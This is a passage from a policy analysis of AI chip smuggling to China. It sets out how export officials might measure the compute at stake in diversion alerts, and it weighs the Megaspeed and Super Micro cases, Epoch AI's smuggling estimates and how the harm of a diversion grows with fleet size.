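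Neither unit accounts for memory, which matters a lot when companies run models for users. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US limits, counts as less than a sixth of an H100. Yet the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) concluded that H20s had directly enabled the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop its reasoning model R1.

### Where to draw the boundary

A useful principle is to count the compute that a given escalation step could protect. That gives each step its own boundary.

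| Boundary | What to count | Escalation step it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged chips | The chips that failed a check or are missing from a count | Operator query |
| Whole fleet | Every chip on the operator's record, minus those that a reliable recent check has confirmed | On-site inspection |
| Future deliveries | Chips on order that have not yet arrived | Shipment hold |
| Linked buyers | Fleets and orders of firms with shared owners, sites or suppliers | Public listing or prosecution |

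A query is a request for the operator to account for particular chips, so only those chips count toward the compute at stake. An inspector can and should examine everything on site, because an operator who has replaced some servers with dummies may have replaced others. A hold protects only chips that haven't shipped. A listing achieves little if a sister company can place the same order next week.

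The official should count only the share of future deliveries likely to be diverted, since an operator who diverted a tenth of past shipments won't necessarily divert all of the next one. The compute at stake already excludes chips that have gone, so the official should not also reduce r, the share of harm that a step would avert, to account for them.

The chips counted when measuring harm may also differ from those counted when measuring the burden of a wrong flag. If 60 silent chips prompt a hold on 10,000 new ones, an honest operator has to wait for all 10,000. An official who measured harm over the 60 and burden over the 10,000 would almost never order a hold, but might if they also counted the new chips at risk as part of the harm.

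### Megaspeed under four boundaries

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found from customs data that the company had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which is about 50,000 fewer than the company had imported.

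Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the chips in the gap are B200s, which puts the flagged chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The whole fleet comes to roughly 240,000 if half of it is B200s and the rest H100s. The July 2025 order alone would add about 45,000 in future deliveries, and Apex's contracts run to March 2028. However, Reuters could not establish which deals Megaspeed fulfilled. Nobody has published a total for linked buyers, and the overlapping contracts would make one hard to calculate.

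The gap may have an innocent explanation if the chips were in storage. Megaspeed denies any diversion, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence of it. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that an Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but the official would not say whether the stored chips matched the shortfall. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If even 1% of the 136,000 chips were still unidentified, that would be 1,360 chips.

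The authorities and Nvidia have taken every escalation step against Megaspeed short of charges. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. US and Singaporean officers also inspected the company in person that month, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). In November 2026, BIS placed Megaspeed and six other firms, including Apex, on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion in the listing rule and did not say that any had occurred.

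Some chips may have been delivered despite the hold. Megaspeed placed the July 2025 order, a month after Nvidia's "no sell" decision, with Aivres, a California supplier with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. Cryptopolitan also mentions a batch of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and GB300) arriving that November. It isn't clear who supplied the batch, but a hold that binds one seller can stop only the deliveries that seller controls. The official should leave other sellers' deliveries out of the hold's compute at stake, or get those sellers to join the hold.

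Megaspeed's legal position is unsettled. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they lacked enough evidence of an offense by the company's former chief executive, but Singapore is still examining whether the company broke Singaporean law. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Since the listing, the data center company DayOne has cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder.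 That link doesn't establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

If the census accounts for every chip, the compute at stake under the flagged-chip boundary falls to zero. That would weaken the case for the listing but not eliminate it, because BIS based the listing on what the seven firms might do with future chips.

Including linked buyers can also join cases that look separate. The Super Micro indictment doesn't name the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, identifies the buyer as a Bangkok firm and names Alibaba as one of several suspected end customers. Alibaba also rented computing from Megaspeed, as US rules then permitted. Grouping by importer makes the Bangkok firm and Megaspeed two cases, but grouping by suspected customer might make them one.

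### What the chips could train

Compute at stake becomes easier to judge as training capacity. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose that a training run uses 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and that it lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. One H100 then contributes

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

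The 40% and the 90 days are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Time needed to match the next fleet's 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64 | 2 × 10^23 | 7.7 years |
| Medium | 2,000 | 6 × 10^24 | 6.2 years |
| Large | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | – |

The calculation assumes that the chips form a single well-connected cluster, but diverted chips may never do so. Training one large model requires fast links among all the chips. Smuggled chips often reach China through resellers, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At 250 per buyer, 50,000 diverted chips would form 200 clusters, each able to do at most about 8 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. The formula also ignores electricity, spare parts and breakdowns. In addition, the share of a chip's speed that a training run can use tends to fall as clusters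 grow.

Other omissions make the result too low. A buyer can train for longer than 90 days, or use 8-bit arithmetic and roughly double the speed. It may also add the chips to a cluster it already has, so 2,000 smuggled chips could make a much larger training run possible. And many buyers want chips for running models, which the formula doesn't measure. The result is good enough to tell a small case from a large one, but it could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

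### How much compute smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's study is the most detailed public attempt to add up diverted compute. It estimates the total in two ways, by counting diversions and by counting resales. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China.

The study collected allegations of diversion from indictments and journalism in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Some cases also include evidence of resale.

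| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 |
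| College student | 6 | 2 |
| Total, as Epoch AI gives it | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, so the study applied a general discount for inaccurate reports, keeping 80% of the volume in its median case. It applied further discounts to the two largest alleged diversions, modeling Super Micro's as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers and Megaspeed's as between zero and 50,000 chips.

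It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that about 25% of diverted compute is detected, a rate influenced by detection estimates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The 90% range for this rate is 10% to 80% in the study's main text but 10% to 60% in one of its notes. The study estimated that about 530,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

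The study estimated resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US blocked sales of even the H20, because reporters had found one reseller moving nearly $400 million of chips in that period. Some buyers bypass the gray market by arranging their own smuggling, so the study assumed that sellers handle 82% of the total and scaled up the estimate to include the rest. The result was about 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

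The combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The chip count is lower, 466,000, because many of the chips were B200s. These figures exclude computing that Chinese customers rent abroad.

The combined interval is narrower than either of the two intervals it combines, partly because the study averages random draws from both. Averaging cancels out errors only if they are independent, but some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. Earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk adds up to a similar 452,000, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method.

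### Two cases and most of the known compute

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the case list, or about 89%. The other ten cases total about 30,000. An agency that caught only the next two schemes of that size would seem to do very well.

Both of the large figures could shrink. The Super Micro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of servers went to the Southeast Asian buyer and that most were diverted to China, but it explicitly places only $510 million of them there. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has been moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling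 Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). As of May 2026, prosecutors had not named the company in the case (Fortune, 2026).

Even if Megaspeed diverted nothing and only the $510 million in the Super Micro case reached China, known diversion would still be concentrated in one case. At Epoch AI's rate per dollar, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which would be half of the known total.

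Detection bias is a bigger problem than doubtful allegations. The list contains only schemes that someone found, and large ones are probably easier to find because they involve more people and shipments and leave gaps in customs data that a journalist can spot from another country. Epoch AI applies one detection rate to all diverted compute, which is reasonable for estimating the total but not for estimating how it divides between large and small schemes.

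The bias would have to be strong, though not impossibly so, to overturn the pattern. The two large cases hold 8.4 times as much compute as the rest, so large schemes would account for less than half of all smuggled compute only if their detection rate were more than 8.4 times that of small ones. With invented detection rates of 60% for large schemes and 10% for small ones, the true totals would be 420,000 and 300,000. Large schemes would then account for 58% of the compute instead of 89%, and the overall total of 720,000 would still be well within Epoch AI's interval.

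People who look for small diversions find them. The research nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Reporters have also found dozens of Chinese sellers with small stocks. However, a small seller may have bought from a large smuggling ring, so many small sales don't imply many small diversions.

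Cases of intermediate size also keep appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, enough to rank fourth in Epoch AI's list. The evidence supports prioritizing large fleets for inspection, but nobody has measured how much small diversions add up to, so it doesn't support dismissing small alerts on the ground that the total is small.

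### Size limits in rules and proposals

In November 2026, BIS tied a license requirement to a specific amount of rented compute. It had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

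Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that an exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The limit equals about 758 H100s or 300 B200s.

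BIS adds up the TPP across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provide 500 H100s to Chinese customers are therefore over the limit. The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centers that were over the limit before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying US-headquartered buyers. Those licenses should give BIS better records for counting chip fleets there.

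Other limits range from a handful of servers to a supercomputer. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS has mostly rescinded, let a company receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. An older rule covers exports for Chinese supercomputers. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, would require monitoring of even very small clusters.

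| Rule or proposal | Limit | Approximate H100s | What exceeding it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | 16 | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | Proposal |
| BIS remote-access rule | 12 million TPP for covered customers, across linked data centers | 758 | Exporters need a license to supply the data center | In force since November 19, 2026 |
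| AI Diffusion Rule exception | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | 1,700 | The company's further imports lose the exception | Rescinded |
| Supercomputer end-use rule | 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision in one system | 3,000 | Exporters need a license for items going into the system | In force |

The supercomputer limit shows how much the choice of unit matters. The House Select Committee on the CCP equates the limit, 200 petaflops, with roughly 4,550 H20s. Those chips equal about 3,000 H100s by 32-bit speed but only about 680 by 8-bit speed.

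Each of these limits determines when a lawful buyer or seller needs permission or when a facility needs monitoring, not when to act on a diversion alert, and none accounts for how likely diversion is. Using the 758-H100 limit to screen alerts would be a particularly bad mistake, because shipping 500 H100s to China without a license is illegal even though renting the same number to a Chinese company may not be. It would also give smugglers a reason to split their orders. The remote-access rule does offer a precedent for the linked-buyer boundary, since it adds up compute across sites that work as one.

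## How the harm of a missed diversion grows with its size

Ten times as many smuggled chips may do more or less than ten times the harm. How harm grows with fleet size helps determine whether the break-even probability (p*) falls or rises as fleets get larger. Four patterns are plausible, and each would lead to different thresholds.

| Pattern | Why harm would grow this way | p*, small fleet | p*, medium fleet | p*, large fleet |
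|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Resale pools smuggled chips, so each one adds equally to China's stock | 26% | 10.5% | 10% |
| Stepped | Only a cluster big enough for a frontier training run matters | Never worth escalating | Never worth escalating | 10% |
| Diminishing | A buyer with many chips gains less from each extra one | 5% | 10.5% | 36% |
| Floor | A few chips do serious harm if the user is, say, a military laboratory | 0.9% | 10.5% | 10% |

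The values of p* are illustrative and reuse the invented costs from earlier (f = 1, K = 100 and, in the proportional case, r·h = 9). The stepped row assumes no harm below 10,000 H100-equivalents and, from that size up, a fixed harm equal to that of a large fleet in the proportional row. In the diminishing row, harm grows with the square root of size. In the floor row, every diversion does at least as much harm as an ordinary one of 2,000 H100-equivalents.

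In the stepped pattern, p* is lowest right at the step, at about 2%, because a missed diversion already does its full harm there, while a wrong flag still does fairly little.

### Resale and the proportional pattern

The argument that harm grows in proportion to the number of chips diverted rests on China's working market for smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal inside China and that most pass through middlemen. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of servers and 400 for listings of loose cards, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. In such a market, a lab that wants 2,000 chips can assemble them from many small diversions,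 so it matters little which fleet any one chip came from.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on a count of supply, which includes some rented Western compute, and at 2.8 million based on a rougher estimate of demand. A small fleet would add 0.002% to the lower figure, a medium fleet 0.07%, and a large fleet 1.9%.

Because these shares are so small, the harm from a single fleet can be nearly proportional to its size even if total harm isn't proportional to China's stock. For example, if total harm grew with the square root of the stock, each extra chip would matter less than the one before, but a large fleet would still do only about half a percent less harm per chip than a small one.

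Smuggled chips are a far larger share of China's compute than of the world's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, but whether that is fair depends on which of these totals the smuggled chips are compared with.

Not all diverted chips are pooled, though. Some end users arrange their own smuggling, and a large scheme may deliver everything to one customer. The harm from those deliveries depends on whether the customer gets enough chips to do something it couldn't do before.

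### What a frontier training run takes

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips as one machine, which is the basis for the stepped pattern. One way to test it is to compare the three example fleets with real runs. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the operations that went into many leading models. For a newer one, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail for a calculation. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters, the part of the model that processes each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The standard estimate is six operations per active parameter per token:

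6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

That leaves out the later stages of training. The table compares each run with what the fleets could do in 90 days under the earlier assumptions.

| Model | Developer | Operations | Small fleet | Medium fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.4 × 10^24 | 6% | 1.8 times the run | 46 times |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.2 × 10^24 | 5% | 1.5 times | 37 times |
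| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2% | 64% | 16 times |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.3% | 41% | 10 times |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 0.3% | 9% | 2.4 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0.04% | 1.2% | 31% |

Epoch AI labels its figures for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The shares of each training run that a fleet could complete may also be too high, because they are based on training using 40% of the chips' peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At 25%, the medium fleet could still supply slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3's run used, but only 40% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's used.

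A medium fleet was roughly what a leading Chinese model needed in 2024 and 2025. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, puts DeepSeek-V3's cluster at 2,048 chips, which is consistent with this. Matching the US frontier would take far more compute. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that one xAI site, Colossus 2, has about 555,000 Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100s each, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Even a large fleet is less than 4% of the site's total.

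The harm jumps when a buyer has enough chips for a training run, so the size of the jump's threshold depends on which run officials are worried about. Even for a single run, officials mostly can't tie the jump to a particular delivery size, because buyers rarely start with no chips and their stock is uncertain. Suppose that a run needs 2,000 H100-equivalents and that a buyer's current stock is equally likely to be any amount from zero to 2,000. A delivery of 64 then has about a 3% chance of giving the buyer enough for the run, and a delivery of 500 has a 25% chance. The expected harm is proportional to the size of the delivery, even though the harm itself comes all at once.

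The stepped pattern holds only in that chips which arrive ready to work together are worth more. Epoch AI describes China's domestic chips as divided among many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs much harder, though not impossible. A matched set of 2,000 Nvidia chips with its network switches solves this problem, unlike 2,000 assorted chips.

Several reports connect restricted chips to leading Chinese labs, Moonshot in particular. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed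 a deal to rent 32 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the servers hold eight chips each, they are equivalent to 640 H100s, which in 90 days could perform almost half of the computation used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. An alert of that size would still look minor if it were ranked by size alongside Megaspeed.

Other evidence comes from the models themselves. The research group UnemploymentLabs found what it believes are traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and two other Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Such a trace would identify the type of chip but not its location, so the labs could have rented the chips abroad. Developers' disclosures don't help much either, since Hugging Face, which hosts open models, found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than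 40% of the models it examined.

CNAS used a model to estimate that smuggled chips provided 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. For compute used to run models, the median estimate is 6%. The range is too wide to put a number on the harm, but the estimates suggest that smuggled chips matter for both training and running models.

### Most AI work can use scattered chips

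The training run that produces a finished model takes up a small part of a lab's computing budget. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. The rest went to uses such as experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of actual operations than of spending. But the estimates also leave out the compute that serves customers, and including it would lower the final runs' share.

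Many experiments fit on a small cluster. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and having its answers scored, is also fairly easy to divide, because separate machines can generate the attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a "preemptible" service for this stage, meaning that other jobs can interrupt its machines. The machines still have to receive each updated version of the model, which is awkward over slow links, so this work suits scattered clusters better than scattered single chips.

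Serving a model to users is the easiest work to spread across buildings. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up at least 800 gigabytes. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two servers. With 64 H100s, an operator could run four copies, each in a different building.

A shortage of compute for running models can hold a lab back too. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions when users rushed to its Kimi K3 model, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). When Moonshot later looked for data centers in Europe, it mainly wanted capacity for running models but also asked about training clusters (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

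This favors the proportional pattern, since 64 extra chips do 64 chips' worth of serving, and it suggests that harm per chip is lower when the chips are scattered. Epoch AI's best guess, based on job postings, is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. A smuggled chip that serves users may therefore do work that a Huawei chip could have done, while one in a training cluster is much harder to replace.

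### Do buyers run out of uses for chips?

Theory supports the diminishing pattern, because each equal improvement in a model tends to require multiplying the compute. A lab's second 50,000 chips should therefore improve its models less than the first 50,000. If buyers were close to having enough compute, p* should rise steeply for the largest fleets.

Chinese labs still behave as though they are short of compute. Within two weeks of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking more Blackwell chips for a significantly larger successor (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies lawfully owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to an Epoch AI article on labs with little compute.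 Such labs find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users.

Diminishing returns presumably set in at some fleet size, but there is little sign of them at 50,000 H100-equivalents. An official who raised the threshold for large fleets because of diminishing returns would be relying on a theory that goes against most of what buyers are doing.

### Fifty-six chips and the case for a floor

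In September 2026, C4ADS reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. If all 56 chips were A100s, they would provide as much compute as 18 H100s.

A ranking by size alone would put these purchases last. They come to less than 0.01% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025, and are well below the 223 H100-equivalents needed to justify an inspection in the earlier example with scarce inspectors. But if one of the buyers was designing weapons, few officials would say that purchase mattered less than a video-game company's purchase of a few hundred chips.

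The individual purchases look less alarming on paper. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists several. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS flags the university because the university has supplied a design institute that belongs to a state-owned shipbuilder and defense manufacturer. Ties to the state are normal for Chinese universities, so they aren't good evidence of military use. C4ADS's count of 56 is a minimum, because it could count only chips that the documents named, and buyers often included chips in large orders for many products, where they were easy to miss.

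*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) identifies military buyers more directly, drawing on more than 3,800 procurement records. The buyers include operational units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and cyber warfare organizations, supplied through a network of 374 companies. An award names the winning bidder but doesn't prove that anything arrived, a weakness The Wire China points out in similar documents. Costello also found that export controls had caused shortages for military buyers, which suggests that they can't easily get equivalent chips elsewhere.

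These users need far less compute than a frontier lab because they don't have to train a frontier model. DeepSeek has published V4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with two H100 servers (sixteen chips) can run it. For a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit, the first sixteen chips might therefore matter more than the next thousand.

An alert rarely identifies the final user, which limits how far a floor can lower p*. In the opening table, the floor cuts p* for a small fleet from 26% to 0.9%, but only because the calculation treats the user as certain to be dangerous. Suppose the official instead weights the floor's harm by the chance that the user is dangerous, and adds it to the ordinary harm of the 64 chips. Then p* is 20% if that chance is 1%, and 1.7% if it is 50%. So a floor is useful mainly when the official has specific evidence about the buyer.

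### What the buyer could have used instead

The harm of a diversion is the difference between what the buyer does with the chips and what it would have done without them, so the harm is smaller when the buyer has a good alternative. If the buyer could have lawfully replaced 70% of the diverted compute, an escalation threshold p* of 10% would rise to about 27%.

Lawful sales are the closest substitute for diverted chips. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy could allow just under a million of these chips, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Eye on China reports a limit of 75,000 chips for each of ten approved companies. Deliveries may be much lower, because Beijing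 approves imports selectively and has reportedly tied some approvals to purchases of domestic chips.

A smuggled H100 may save an approved company little more than time and money, but the company could not replace a smuggled B300 with a lawful purchase. The license conditions aim to exclude military users, so lawful H200 sales do little to reduce the harm when smuggled chips reach a dangerous buyer.

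Labs rarely use domestic chips to pre-train large models, so counting those chips overstates how much they help. Their supply is also limited. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. If one B300 equals 2.5 H100s, one large diverted fleet would equal an eighth to a third of Huawei's output for the year.

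Renting chips abroad has been the easiest alternative to obtaining diverted ones. US law did not stop cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese firms in early November, when Hess (2026) reported on Moonshot's search in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Two weeks later, the remote-access rule restricted these sales. Tang and Tran had warned in February that tighter limits on renting could push buyers toward smuggling. Such limits also make each successful diversion more harmful, because the buyer's alternative is worse.

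Chips also lose importance with age. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a fleet that equals 1% of a quarter's sales today would equal about 0.06% of a quarter's sales in three years. But the Institute for Progress finds that past generations stayed in frontier training for roughly four years, and that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used H100-generation chips.

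### Does hardware still limit capability?

Some critics reject the premise that more chips mean more harm. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls based on hardware no longer suit AI. Developers now get large gains from better algorithms and model designs, and DeepSeek released a competitive model far more cheaply than its US rivals despite having fewer chips. A country's advantage may also depend on how widely it uses AI, and smaller models are often enough for that.

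Epoch AI's own figures are perhaps the best evidence for this view. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145 and Grok 4 scores 147 on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, yet their estimated training compute differs by a factor of about 120. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but no plausible correction would close that gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the newer Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published.

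One reply is that part of the efficiency depends on other labs' compute. Distillation trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it takes fewer operations, but only after someone else has done the expensive training run. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using it on Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Just Security cites a Brookings Institution observation that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get close to US performance with far less compute.

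Kimi K3 also fits the critics' argument poorly. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, and the US government says its developer used banned chips. It costs $0.94 per task to run, only a little less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported by The Decoder.

Better algorithms don't make a diverted chip harmless, either. If a new method doubles what a lab can do with each chip, 2,000 smuggled chips do the work that 4,000 did before. Efficiency would reduce the harm only if labs had no use for extra compute, and labs that stop selling subscriptions because they lack capacity can still use more.

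The critics are right that nobody can convert operations into capability at a fixed rate, so any absolute figure for H is doubtful. If chips matter only half as much as officials think, harm is half as large for every fleet and every p* rises. The order in which officials handle alerts changes much less, because harm shrinks by the same proportion for small and large fleets.

### What escalation can still save

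The share of the harm that escalation would avert, r, is close to zero for chips already running in a Chinese data center, because US inspectors can't collect them.

Most of what escalation can save is in later shipments. Epoch AI notes that the Super Micro scheme allegedly grew over time and switched to Blackwell chips once they became available. Growth of this kind makes early action much more valuable. Take an invented scheme that ships 1,000 chips in its first quarter and doubles every quarter for a year, for a total of 15,000. A hold after the first quarter stops 14,000 of them, or 93%. A hold after the third stops 8,000, or 53%. By the end of the year there is nothing left to stop. In a scheme like this, the alert that is easiest to dismiss as small comes when r is highest. (These percentages serve as r only if H covers the whole scheme, including the chips already gone.)

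The easier it is for a buyer to replace lost chips, the lower r is. China has dozens of sellers, so a buyer who loses one supplier can often find another, though with some delay and at a higher price. Replacing a matched cluster of 2,000 of the latest chips is harder than replacing a few servers, so r is probably higher for large orders of new chips.

Deterrence raises r, because acting on one case may discourage others. The effect has probably been weak so far. CNAS observes that China's long history of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. One smuggler in Epoch AI's list reportedly bought chips for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million, and CNAS thinks penalties in several of the 2024 cases could have exceeded $200 million. A $200 million penalty outweighs a $53 million margin only if the smuggler has more than about a 27% chance of paying it.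 Epoch AI's central estimate is that only about a quarter of diverted compute is discovered, and not every discovery leads to a penalty.

Deterrence therefore depends on an agency following cases through to a public listing or prosecution, which can deter other smugglers. A private query deters hardly anyone except the operator who receives it. Officials should credit the public steps with some deterrence in r, but they should not assume a large effect, since nobody has measured one.

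### A rule for size, relevance and users

The evidence fits a mostly proportional pattern, with more weight on chips that suit frontier training and a separate amount for dangerous users. A simple way to combine these is

H = h × (n·w + q·D)

- h is the harm per H100-equivalent of a diversion fully suited to frontier training.
- n is the compute at stake, in H100-equivalents.
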